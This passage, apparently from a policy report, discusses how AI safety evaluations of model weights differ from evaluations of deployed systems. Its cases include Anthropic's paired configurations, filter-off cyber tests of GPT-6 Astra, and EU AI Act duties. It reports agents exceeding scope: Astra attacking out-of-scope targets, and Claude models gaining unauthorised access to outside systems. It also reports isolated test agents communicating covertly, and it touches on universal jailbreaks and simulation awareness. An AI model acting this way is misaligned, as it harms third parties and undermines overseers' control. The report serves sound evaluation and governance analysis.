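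Barrett and colleagues suggest either testing the deployed agent with its harness and tools or narrowing the claim to what the evaluators tested. Narrowing the claim takes less work, but it leaves no safety argument for the deployed system. They also want a safety case to list which changes would require a new assessment. DeepMind's case covers "immediate successors" of the model within four months. Under that rule, the old conclusion may apply to a new model, but the rule leaves open whether it still applies if the same model gets a new harness or broader access the next day.

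A list of components is useful only if it includes the connections between them. In July 2026, test agents that were supposed to be isolated turned out to be communicating. The newsletter Platformer described the models as writing notes to each other. The boundary declared for the test therefore left out a channel through which the agents could influence one another.

### Identical weights under two names

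Anthropic's 2026 releases draw an unusually clear line between the model and its safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model that share the same weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other high-risk fields. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

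Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public will experience, and each section of the card identifies the configuration used. This is sensible because the weights can do more than an ordinary customer can get from them, so results from one configuration would be misleading about the other.

The card is less clear about what Mythos 5.1 includes. Its summary says that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", while the section on evaluations says that it has none. These statements could describe different systems, since a vetted customer may still meet some filters that were absent from the tests. Anthropic also tests a third version, "helpful-only", which has no safeguards of any kind. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, so an evaluator can remove them only by using a different version of the model. In a test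 of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows that a product can also contain more than one model. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety filters did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. A low score for Fable 5 on a dangerous task may therefore be Opus 4.8's score, so it is weak evidence of what the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 can do.

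Anthropic had assessed the alignment of Mythos 5, meaning how far its behaviour matched what its developers intended, and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. The inference is reasonable when the shared model writes the answer. When the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, the inference also depends on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found to be about as well aligned. If Opus 4.8 had behaved much worse, the identical weights would have been a poor reason to expect similar behaviour from Fable 5. The card for the 5.1 models includes a section on the effect of this fallback.

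### Astra with and without its filters

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity after tests in which the model found and exploited flaws in well-protected software. Most users could not confirm the published rating themselves, because public versions carry safeguards against such use and refuse advanced cyber requests. These refusals don't contradict the rating, which describes what the model can do rather than what OpenAI's service will let people do with it.

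A developer needs the success rate without filters to gauge the danger if the filters fail, and the rate with filters to gauge the ordinary risk while they work. Suppose a model without filters completes a dangerous task in 80% of attempts, and the filters stop 99% of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. But an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the filters whatever the request, succeeds in 80%. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

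AISI tests models with the developers' cyber filters switched off for a similar reason. According to AISI, this brings out a model's underlying capabilities, but the test conditions don't reflect how the public gets the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) covers a test of a pre-release version of Astra that AISI published in September 2026. A supply-chain attack harms its targets through software they rely on. In a simulation with the filters off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

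This result is about behaviour as well as ability, so it depends on more of the composite. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might have been quite different if a person had answered these requests. AISI could estimate the effect of the automated reply by rerunning the test with a refusal in its place. When AISI tried stricter instructions, which said that only listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

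OpenAI viewed the same model more favourably, describing Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. In AISI's test, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol. These results can both be correct, because OpenAI used ordinary work in Codex, whereas AISI used cyber tasks with the filters off, and completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness. The tests differed in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement, but neither supports a general claim that one model is safer than the other.

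AISI says the main limitation of its result is simulation awareness, since a model may behave differently when it notices signs that it is in a simulation. AISI thinks Astra might attempt similar behaviour outside one. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such behaviour, and AISI thinks sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed. These protections are all part of the deployed system, so a test with the filters off can show why they are needed but not whether they are enough.

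### Models and systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI models from AI systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. According to the Act's preamble, a model is an essential part of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. A general-purpose AI system is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

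The distinction determines who has which duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. Many of the duties for systems depend instead on how the system is used, so a company that sells a product for screening job applicants has obligations that the model's developer may not have.

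The Act doesn't entirely separate models from systems. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it must weigh several criteria, one of which includes the tools the model can access. In this report's terms, the law assigns the risk to the model but uses properties of a composite as evidence.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Its safety and security chapter calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art, and mentions fine-tuning and adapting the harness, tools and computing budget. Signatories should match both the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage and the harnesses and tools expected in normal use. This is close to judging a model by what it could do in any composite that likely attackers or likely products would use, which is more demanding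 than a locked-harness protocol.

OpenAI and Anthropic also assign capability ratings to models and then attach requirements to deployments. For a model at Astra's level, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during development and before release. The model could take unauthorised actions even if no customer ever gets access, so OpenAI's own staff and test environments are part of the deployment, much as DeepMind's are in its safety case for internal use.

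Anthropic's capability ratings also depend on more than the model's weights. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgment is about the model and a person together, and the result would be different for someone with more or less skill. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, functionally replacing rare experts, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

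Anthropic's alignment rating also covers more than the weights. In 2026 the company raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after an outside testing environment had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. The harm required both the models' behaviour and the internet connection, and an assessment of the weights alone would have covered only the behaviour.
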